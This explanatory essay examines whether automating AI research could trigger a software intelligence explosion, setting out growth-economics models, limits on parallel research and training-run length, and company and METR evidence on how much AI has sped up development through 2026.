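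Toner and colleagues nevertheless suggest several things companies could disclose. Two bear directly on slow experiments: how much compute goes to experiments designed mainly by AI rather than by people, and how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed training loss is falling. A company with both figures could compare the improvement per chip-hour from AI-designed and human-designed experiments. If AI-designed experiments brought many times more, that would support Greenblatt's guess about better researchers, even if every run still took as long as before.

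## A ceiling on useful parallel research

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a summary of his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, that only a limited number of researchers can work usefully at once. Many forecasts of a software intelligence explosion leave out experiment compute and relate progress to the number of researchers, using an equation from growth economics in which enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast.

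### Jones's equation

In 1990, the economist Paul Romer published a model in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to the amount of research. As *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* recounts, Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the number of researchers had grown enormously over the past century, while economic growth had not sped up at all. The equation that bears Jones's name allows for this:

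A′ = d × L^m × A^(1 − b)

A is the level of technology, A′ is the speed at which it rises, L is the number of researchers, and d is a constant. In AI research, A usually stands for the efficiency of algorithms, so that when A doubles, the same result takes half as much computing. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

A′/A = d × L^m / A^b

The exponent b measures how much harder ideas get to find. If b is 0.25, the growth rate halves each time technology improves 16-fold, unless the number of researchers rises. The exponent m measures the stepping-on-toes effect and is normally at most 1. Doubling the rate of progress takes twice as many researchers if m is 1, and four times as many if m is 0.5.

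There is little evidence on the value of m, the exponent on the number of parallel researchers. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI progress used 0.7, and *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* argues for a heavier penalty on parallel work, which would add about five years to the model's timeline. At m = 0.4, a thousand researchers achieve only as much as one of them working 16 times as fast (1,000^0.4 ≈ 16). If the thousand would in fact achieve much more than that, m must be higher than 0.4.

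Historical growth rates can determine only the ratio of m to b, not their separate values. Growth stays steady when m times the growth rate of L equals b times the growth rate of A. If algorithms have improved 1.9 times as fast as the number of researchers has grown, then m = 0.95 with b = 0.5 fits the data, and so does m = 0.38 with b = 0.2. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore estimates only such ratios.

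### The usual condition for an explosion

Suppose AI systems do all the research. The number of AI researchers a company can run is then proportional to its chips, C, and to the efficiency of its algorithms, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

A′/A = d × C^m × A^(m − b)

With a fixed number of chips, only the last factor can change. If m is greater than b, each improvement in efficiency raises the growth rate. If the two are equal, growth stays steady, and if m is smaller, growth slows. Economists often write the condition for accelerating growth, or an explosion, as r > 1, where r = m/b.

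Tadepalli compares his own estimate of r, which concerns the cost of running AI models, with earlier ones for other kinds of software:

| What improved | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Running AI models at a fixed level of performance | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. That estimate is based on training efficiency, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that nobody knows how to convert a gain in training efficiency into a number of extra researchers.

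Chan and colleagues also calculated how quickly progress would accelerate. They averaged earlier estimates from three fields of AI research, which gave m = 1.40 and b = 1.01. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

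An m of 1.40 is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Compute grew alongside the number of researchers in the historical data, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from compute. If both exponents were half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months.

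Tadepalli also objects that Jones's equation implausibly allows enough first-year computer science students to replace any brilliant researcher. In his own model, an explosion therefore requires AI systems both to become cheaper to run and to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his simulations, which drew their inputs from the range of published evidence. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, and his model omits experiment compute.

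### Why the equation may fail for millions of researchers

Tadepalli's model, like the standard one, still treats m as a constant, so doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor. At m = 0.5, going from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 makes progress 1.41 times as fast, and so does going from one billion to two billion. At the same m, a project that takes a year would take ten minutes with 2.8 billion times as many people.

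Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Engineers have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds, before the factory becomes more productive. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes.

This kind of limit may never have mattered much before, but automation could suddenly enlarge the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one set of tests, AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided that expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's. For a company with 2,000 human researchers, that would be a 10,000-fold increase, which at m = 0.5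 would make progress 100 times as fast.

The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold, so historical data can't show whether a much larger jump would have the effect the equation predicts. Chan and colleagues acknowledge, citing Trammell's paper, that such models may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour.

Trammell proposes that effective research depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide a problem, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results. His example is Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents. He thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a lack of researchers was the main constraint. If so, the ceiling would barely show in the historical data, which can neither confirm it nor rule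 it out.

### Slower explosions and steady growth

In a simplified version of this idea, P is the largest amount of research that people or AI systems can usefully do at once, and the smaller of L and P takes the place of L:

A′/A = d × min(L, P)^m / A^b

The outcome depends on how quickly P rises as technology improves. With a fixed number of chips, L doubles whenever A doubles. If m = 0.5 and b = 0.25, useful research has to rise only 1.41-fold per doubling of A to keep growth steady, because 1.41^0.5 = 2^0.25. An explosion therefore requires P to rise more than 1.41-fold each time A doubles.

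Suppose that technology used to double every 12 months. Automation then quadruples the amount of useful research and brings it up to the ceiling, so the next doubling takes six months. With these invented numbers, Trammell's three cases look like this:

| Rise in P per doubling of A | Tenth doubling takes | First ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold or more | 1.3 months | 31 months |
| 1.68-fold | 2.8 months | 42 months |
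| 1.41-fold | 6 months | 60 months |

In the top row, parallelization technology (P) keeps up with the number of AI researchers, so the explosion happens as the standard model predicts. In the middle row, the technology improves more slowly than the number of researchers grows, but faster than steady growth requires. Progress still accelerates, but the explosion takes longer. In the bottom row, automation has permanently doubled the growth rate, but growth doesn't accelerate any further. If P rose by less than 1.41-fold, each doubling would take longer than the last.

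The simplified formula can't be right in the long run because it implies infinite progress after about 38 months in the top row and 72 months in the middle one, which physical limits rule out. It is more useful for comparing the early stages, where the first two cases differ by less than a year over ten doublings.

Historical estimates of r are still useful in Trammell's model because an r below 1 rules out an explosion, whether or not a ceiling exists. If r is above 1, forecasters also need to know how quickly P can rise.

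### Where the ceiling comes from

No company could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell points out that even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it within the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they choose better after seeing earlier results.

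Experiments therefore form chains, as do the steps within a training run. Trammell calls this serial depth. Shortening the chains takes better technology, such as faster chips. In a software intelligence explosion, the chips stay the same, so better software would have to shorten the chains, for example through training methods that need fewer steps. Better coordination among agents would not help with this part of the ceiling.

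The other limit on useful parallel research is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can plan work that doesn't overlap, learn from each other's results, spread out over promising directions and combine their work. Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time improvement in coordination, because new copies of an AI system need little onboarding.

An improvement like this raises the ceiling but does not remove it. Suppose that, after the jump, parallelization technology could handle 16 times as many AI researchers as the company has. As in the bottom row of the table, P then rises 1.41-fold with each doubling of A, while the number of researchers doubles. The spare capacity runs out after eight doublings, because 1.41^8 = 16. If the first doubling takes six months, the researchers reach the ceiling after about 28 months, when progress is four times as fast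 as at the start, and it stays at that speed.

If there were room for 10,000 times as many researchers instead of 16 times as many, they would reach the ceiling after about 37 months, and by then progress would be 100 times as fast. A ceiling that high might make little practical difference. A forecast therefore depends on how far the ceiling is above the current number of researchers and how quickly it rises.

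Raising the ceiling is also a research problem that a company can't solve instantly by assigning more agents. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) examines a separate limit, the time an improvement takes to reach the next model, and notes that limits on parallel work may take effect first.

### Ways around the ceiling

Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and he lists several ways AI could speed up research besides adding researchers. AI systems may develop better research taste, the sense of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, much faster than people can. They are also unlikely to leave a company to start a competitor, and some growth models suggest that staying would help progress greatly.

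Companies could also make their AI researchers' thinking more varied than that of human researchers. Copies of the same model now share their biases, which Trammell considers a severe limitation. In his example, Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein could have. He thinks developers should eventually be able to train much more varied teams. Such teams would probably duplicate less work, which would raise the ceiling itself.

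Davidson co-wrote both Forethought's case for a software intelligence explosion and Chan's paper. The latter describes ways to work around a shortage of experiments, including better predictions from small runs, experiments that need less compute, and finding algorithmic improvements without experiments. To deal with long training runs, it suggests that developers could keep improving the same model after pretraining, or use more efficient methods that reach a given capability with less training. Both would reduce serial depth, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far developers can take either approach.

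Future agents might also coordinate by passing their internal states to each other instead of writing messages. That could greatly reduce coordination overhead, but the agents would still have to wait for a training run to finish.

The ceiling applies to research, and production can still grow. Two identical factories make twice as many robots as one, but two teams that discover the same algorithm achieve little more than one team would. An economy in which robots build more robots could therefore keep accelerating for a time even if research could not. This growth would not be a software intelligence explosion, because it needs new factories and chips.

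### How to measure it

Trammell says researchers have barely studied how quickly parallelization technology improves. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much the tools change that size.

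A larger group of agents gets further and so meets harder problems, which could make its extra agents look less useful than they are. To separate this effect from the inefficiency of working in parallel, researchers could start every group from the same program and measure how long each takes to reach the same result. If m is 0.5, 100 agents should need one day to do what ten agents do in 3.2 days. Under Jones's equation, the ratio should be the same between 1,000 agents and 100, and between 10,000 and 1,000. If there is a ceiling, the larger group's advantage should shrink as the groups grow and eventually disappear.

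Trammell also suggests examining past improvements to see which could have been found at the same time. If each of two changes helps as much without the other as with it, different teams could have discovered them in parallel. If one helps only after the other has been made, people probably had to find them in order. The speedrun's records include both kinds of pairs, though they come from a very small model.

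Kim and colleagues gave their agent teams no more computing power than a single agent, so their tests answer only part of the question. Tadepalli's estimates, published three months after Trammell's report, improve the evidence on r but don't test whether m falls as the number of researchers grows.

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that direct evidence was still lacking on how much training runs and other slow processes would hold back AI progress. Much of the relevant data exists only inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring these companies to report how far training runs and experiments limit their progress, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

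## How the time per model generation limits self-improvement

Many improvements reach AI researchers only through a newly trained model, and pretraining a frontier model has typically taken about three months. Most models of a software intelligence explosion omit this delay and assume that AI researchers benefit from an improvement as soon as they find it.

### The retraining objection

Forethought's 2025 report on software intelligence explosions, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, includes a toy model without this delay. In the model, AI systems take two months to double the efficiency of their own software the first time, and each later doubling takes 75 per cent as long as the one before. Any number of doublings would therefore take at most 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months in total.

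If each doubling takes effect only after a two-month training run, the first ten doublings take 27.5 months instead of 7.5, and later ones take at least two months each.

Eth and Davidson think retraining would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. Their main reason is that developers can use a gain in training efficiency to shorten runs as well as to improve models. In their example, runs take two months, and then better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. A developer could cut the next run to a third of its length, or 20 days, and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model.

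Developers would also have more reason to shorten training runs. Eth and Davidson think software efficiency could eventually double every few days. If it doubled every four days, the best run length according to the formula would be just under six days.

They concede that this may not work. A developer that uses efficiency gains to shorten its training runs has fewer of those gains left to improve its models, and progress might then be too slow to keep accelerating.

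### How large the delay could be

Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he presents as a rough research note, tries to estimate the delay. He first estimates how many times software has to double before progress becomes twice as fast. If retraining takes no time, his best guess is five, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

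With retraining, a development cycle consists of research followed by training, so halving its length requires halving both. Five doublings halve the research time, and a sixth halves the training time by letting the developer train an equally good model with half the compute. Acceleration therefore takes about 20 per cent longer. The delay matters more if progress would otherwise have accelerated very quickly. For example, if one doubling would have been enough without retraining, two are needed with it.

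This assumes that developers can keep their chips busy in ever shorter runs. If they can't, Davidson warns, retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplest formula, the length of the shortest efficient run is proportional to the square root of its compute, so a developer already at that limit would have to cut the compute to a quarter to halve the run. That takes two doublings instead of one, for a total of seven.

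Davidson also simulated an explosion in a spreadsheet. The simulation begins after a developer has trained a model for 100 days using 10^29 FLOP, nearly 300 times as much as Grok 3. (By the same formula, the shortest efficient run of that size on H100s would take about 200 days, so the developer would need better chips or larger batches.) In the version without retraining, the developer then uses all of the same chips to search for better algorithms, and every discovery immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. In the version with retraining, the developer uses half of the chips for that search and the other half to keep training the model with the latest algorithms.

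The table shows how long each version takes to reach infinite capability. Davidson expects real progress to run into some other limit before then, so the figures are useful mainly for comparison.

| Doublings needed for progress to become twice as fast | No retraining | Retraining, first run 30 days | Retraining, first run 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
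| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the spreadsheet, retraining makes the explosion take 2 to 3.5 times as long, compared with 1.2 times in the first estimate. The first estimate assumes that developers gradually shorten their runs as AI speeds up research, so runs are already short when AI takes over the research completely. The spreadsheet assumes that this happens while runs still last 30 or 100 days. The delay therefore depends on how suddenly automation arrives. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless runs have already become shorter or developers find large gains that need no retraining.

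Even the slower figures may be too optimistic, because the spreadsheet leaves out the wait for a training run to finish. It assumes that the developer keeps training a single model, which gets a little better every day. A new architecture would usually mean training from scratch, and the AI researchers would gain nothing until the new model overtook the old one. The note is also inconsistent about how quickly the model improves, since one of its tables implies a 13-fold gain in effective training compute after 200 days, while the text gives 100-fold.

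### Improving a model without a new pretraining run

Developers can avoid some of the waiting by improving the model they already have. They can write better prompts, fine-tune the model briefly, or improve its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools or combines several copies into an agent.

As evidence that such methods can achieve a lot, Forethought cites a 2023 analysis by Davidson and colleagues, which found that a single technique often improved results in a particular domain as much as five times more training compute would have, and occasionally as much as 100 times more. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a fivefold gain equals almost a year and a half of progress, and a 100-fold gain more than four years.

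But a technique that helps with mathematics may do little for AI research, and a developer can get each gain only once. An intelligence explosion needs a long series of such gains, and the 2023 figures don't show how many remain. Current models also already include many of the techniques those figures cover.

The fastest methods of self-improvement may be the first to stop producing gains. Ord (2026) estimates in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an AI system could go through a round of redesigning its scaffolding in seconds. He thinks a system that kept redesigning its scaffolding without changing the underlying model would soon stop improving, because scaffolding is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

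Reinforcement learning changes the model itself but takes longer, about three weeks for Olmo 3.1 Think and four for Beam. A developer could still fit several rounds into the time one pretraining run takes, though fewer would fit if the practice tasks were longer.

Forethought mentions three further possibilities. Developers could make a model generate text faster, for instance by storing its weights less precisely. A system that does a month's thinking in a day speeds up research even if it is no more intelligent than before. Developers might also learn to edit parts of an existing model directly, or give up training altogether and let AI researchers design systems explicitly. The last two would reduce the delay most, but they are speculative, and Forethought gives no measurements of what either could achieve.

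### Ord's argument

Suppose none of these methods removes the need to wait for a new model. Ord asks whether progress could still accelerate without limit. He starts from the economists' models, which treat progress as continuous. With a fixed number of chips, Jones's equation takes the form

A′ = k × A^q

where A now stands for the capability of AI, and k and q are constants. If q is above 1, A becomes infinite on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doesn't expect anything real to become infinite. A model with a singularity can still describe part of an explosion well, and he wants to know when it would.

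A real feedback loop takes time to go round. If a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker that plays its signal, the sound needs about a tenth of a second to return, so the noise grows in steps of a tenth of a second. Those steps are so short that a continuous model works well enough. In AI development, a step can last months. Ord therefore describes progress one generation at a time:

A(n + 1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

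A(n) is the capability after n iterations of the loop, and f is the improvement that a system with that capability achieves in the next iteration.

If every model generation takes the same time, only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A is finite on every date, no matter how quickly f grows. For example, if f(A) = A², A reaches infinity on a definite date in the continuous model. In the step-by-step model, the number of digits in A eventually doubles with each generation, so A grows extremely fast but never reaches infinity.

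Ord then lets the generation time change from one trip to the next and proves that A becomes infinite in finite time only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum, however many of them there are.
- The improvements add up to more than any fixed limit.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many generations finish before any given date. If the second fails, A stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many generations. If both hold, infinitely many generations finish by a certain date, and A passes any given level before then.

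Exceeding one condition does not make up for missing the other. Suppose the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The improvements are huge, but the times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the times have a finite sum, and adding 1/n to A in each generation is enough to produce a singularity.

A singularity therefore depends mainly on shorter cycles, and can happen even if each cycle brings a smaller improvement than the last. Ord credits the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with an early example from 1985. Suppose AI systems doing research need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, which means that infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

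### An example with 20 per cent shorter runs

Suppose the first training run takes six months, each later run is 20 per cent shorter, and nothing else takes any time. The total for all generations is

6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months

Now suppose no run can take less than one month. The first nine runs still take 26 months in total. The tenth would have taken about 24 days, so it takes a month instead, as does every run after it.

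| Generation | Finished in month, no floor | Finished in month, one-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| 9 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| 13 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| 19 | 29.6 | 36.0 |
| 100 | just under 30 | 117.0 |

Without the floor, infinitely many generations finish before month 30. With it, only 13 do, and even the hundredth takes almost ten years.

Eth and Davidson wrote that training runs could approach zero length as long as each one is somewhat faster than the last. Ord's first condition is stricter. If the nth run lasts 6/n months (6, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 and so on), each run is shorter than the last and their length approaches zero, but the total time still grows without limit, so the series never produces a singularity.

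It is nevertheless much faster at first, completing 48 generations in the time that the series with 20 per cent shorter runs takes to complete ten. Ord's theorem concerns what happens if a pattern continues forever, so it is a poor guide to which pattern brings more progress in the next two years.

### Why doubling time can mislead

Forecasters often describe progress by its doubling time, which combines the length of a generation with the gain it brings:

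doubling time = generation time / log₂(gain per generation)

Suppose every generation takes six months, and four successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling times are then 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and about three weeks. If the pattern continued, doubling time would shrink towards zero, which would point to a singularity in the usual economic models. But no singularity can occur here, because there are still only two generations a year.

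Doubling time also depends on how researchers measure capability. In Ord's example, chess programs have improved at a roughly steady pace in Elo, the usual rating system. Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the odds have improved exponentially, and progress has a constant doubling time when measured in odds but not in Elo. Researchers have no agreed scale for general intelligence. Generation time avoids this problem because a company can measure it in months.

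### When runs cannot get any shorter

Ord considers it highly unlikely that developers could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. If each generation improves capability by the same percentage, he expects an explosion to go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at the pace they can manage.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall. The growth rate itself rises, so progress is faster than exponential.
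3. Generation times reach their floor. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than in the first phase.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling, perhaps because the available chips or training data allow no more, and growth levels off.

The models with a singularity could fit the second phase well but fail in the third. If each generation added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth in the third phase would be linear.

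Nobody knows the minimum time per model generation. The estimates of about 20 days for an efficient pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP and 46 days for asynchronous training on ten-hour tasks give a rough idea, but better algorithms could reduce both. Testing also adds to this time if it delays the new model's use in research. Anthropic's trial 14-day wait would by itself keep the generation time above two weeks.

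Burtsev reaches a similar result with a model in which each improvement helps later research only after a fixed delay. R in his model compares how much an improvement boosts later research with how much harder further progress becomes. If R is above 1, a small extra gain grows from one cycle to the next, but never faster than at the rate

ln(R) / length of the cycle

Burtsev's main scenarios assume a cycle of six months. With that cycle and an R of 2, the extra gain in his equation might double every 15.6 months at a modest pace of research. Speeding up research tenfold cuts the doubling time to 7.1 months, and speeding it up a hundredfold cuts it to 6.1. Faster research alone cannot bring it below six months, but halving the cycle would lower that limit to three. Adding AI researchers therefore helps a great deal at first and then hardly at all, unless they also shorten the cycle.

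### How fast progress could still be

A floor on generation time rules out a singularity, but growth can still be extremely fast. In the example with a one-month floor, suppose every generation makes training twice as efficient on a fixed number of chips. A run that is 20 per cent shorter than the last does 20 per cent less arithmetic, so effective training compute grows 1.6-fold instead of twofold. Once runs stop getting shorter, effective training compute doubles every month, which is about 4,000-fold a year. The model finished in month 36 then has about 44,000 times as much as the first, compared with 32 times if runs had stayed at six months.

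Short runs allow fast growth, but to achieve it the AI researchers would have to find as large an improvement in one month as they had previously found in six. If they worked no faster, each month would bring only a 1.12-fold gain, and efficiency would grow by the same amount each year as with six-month runs.

Ord stresses that progress could be dangerously fast even without acceleration. If AI made research ten times faster and it stayed at that speed, the world would get a decade's worth of progress each year. The absence of a singularity is therefore little comfort to policymakers who worry about how much time society has to adapt.

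His argument also leaves open how much developers can shorten training runs before they reach the floor. Cutting runs from three months to two weeks would allow more than six times as many generations per year, but if something else keeps runs at two months, developers could fit in only 1.5 times as many.

### Reporting generation times

Ord suggests it may be good policy to require frontier companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Burtsev also lists the length of the development cycle among the quantities researchers need to measure.

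Release dates are a poor measure of the time per model generation, because training runs can overlap. A useful report would therefore say when a training run started and ended, and when staff or AI agents began using the new model in research. It would also separate pretraining from reinforcement learning, since a company may repeat one much more often than the other.

Such reports could show that cycles were getting shorter, but not how far the trend would go. If a company's pretraining runs fell from 90 days to 72 and then to 58, each would be about 20 per cent shorter than the last. These numbers would fit both a trend that stopped at one month and one that continued to a few days. Ord makes the same point about any measurement over a limited period, and recommends also looking for evidence of how quickly and how far developers can reduce generation times.

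## What automation has done to the pace so far

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. These figures are not evidence that developers finish models sooner or that models improve faster. A company could leave all its programming to AI and still wait three months for a training run. It could also release models twice as often with half the improvement in each, which would leave the overall rate of improvement unchanged.

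### How much of the work AI does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the staff's. The figure measures only how long agents run, so a day spent on a dead end counts as much as a day spent solving the problem.

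OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's supply of chips had grown considerably too, so agents may explain only part of the rise. OpenAI had an AI system judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them and estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures.

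Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic defines this as the share of merged lines that it can attribute to Claude. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert such a share into a speed-up. If engineers spent as long directing and checking Claude as they once spent writing the code, they would save no time.

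Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers more than code. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working with no human in the loop). At AL4, Claude "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and none was at AL5. Anthropic calculated these shares from internal records such as Slack messages, using its own models to make the ratings.

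The share of work that AI does also differs from the speed-up it produces. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervising AI takes time.

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, and that it does not represent a speed-up in real training. Engineers have already spent years optimising the code for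 frontier runs, so there is probably much less to gain there.

Employees' own estimates are also high. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff to compare their output with Mythos Preview to what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was four times as much, which the company thinks is somewhat too high. By October, users of its most capable internal model put the figure at around 12 times in informal polls. METR (2026) warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions like these accurately.

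All these figures come from the companies themselves, which also chose what to measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests tracking, among other things, how researchers divide their time. If that included the hours they spend waiting for experiments and training runs, it would be a better measure of serial bottlenecks than the amount of code.

### How often new models come out

Release dates are public, but they are a poor guide to the length of a development cycle. These are some of OpenAI's main releases since 2024:

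| Model | Released | Months since previous row | New pretraining run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | – | Yes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 7 | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 5 | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 13 | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 2.5 | Unconfirmed |

OpenAI described GPT-4o as a new model trained on text, images and sound together, and GPT-4.5 as a step in scaling up pretraining. The other models may also have had new pretraining runs. The table leaves out smaller updates, including several between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Counting them would make the 13-month gap much shorter.

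The gaps between Anthropic's Opus releases have shrunk. Claude 3 Opus came out in March 2024, Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The intervals are 14, 6, 8 and 2 months, not counting the updates in between.

Shorter intervals like these do not prove that Anthropic can develop a model from start to finish faster, since a company can overlap its pretraining runs or release several models from one base. If a new base model takes nine months and further reinforcement learning yields an improved version every three months, customers see a new model every three months, but a better architecture still takes nine months to reach them. A company may also hold a model back for safety work and end up releasing it shortly before its successor.

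The dates when training ended are more informative. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and learned of three unreleased models that finished training in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If these were full pretraining runs of about three months each, they must have overlapped. They could also have been shorter runs, or further training of the same base model. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which without knowing the start dates and the type of training.

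### How fast models improve

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, so researchers can compare models even if they did not all take the same tests. In early 2024, growth in the best score sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15. A later Epoch AI analysis gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The scores of four OpenAI models show how much the rate depends on which two models one compares:

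| Model | Released | Score | Points a year since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The last row looks like an acceleration because the row before it was below the trend. The average gain from o1 to Astra was 14 points a year, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for the period. If the pace had doubled when GPT-5 came out, Astra would have scored about 180.

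The index sped up in 2024, when developers had hardly begun to automate their work. At Anthropic, Claude still wrote almost none of the merged code. The acceleration must have come mainly from something else, such as new training methods or more computing power, so a faster pace in 2026 would not be enough to show that AI was responsible.

### Evidence of a doubling at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI has already sped up AI development comes from an 11-week METR investigation, published on 5 November 2026, which included about 15 interviews with staff. METR estimates that in October, Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

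METR relied partly on Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7, which is lower because it excludes unreleased models. The result surprised many people. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

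METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of this speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI made progress 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. The same calculation gives 1.2 times at the low end of METR's range and 2.1 times at the high end.

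Anthropic had earlier found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. In METR's central estimate, AI accounts for only part of the doubling, which is consistent with that finding. But Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this makes the work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly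 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they give it access and free use of their models.

METR gives two reasons its estimate may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and performance on these may improve faster than on others. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace since then look like an acceleration.

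The timing also makes it hard to attribute the faster growth to AI. The growth began around October 2025, but Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's research and development as late as February 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role at first and that AI's contribution grew later. One possible cause is that developers expanded reinforcement learning from a low starting point, which can bring fast gains for a time before further expansion becomes much more expensive.

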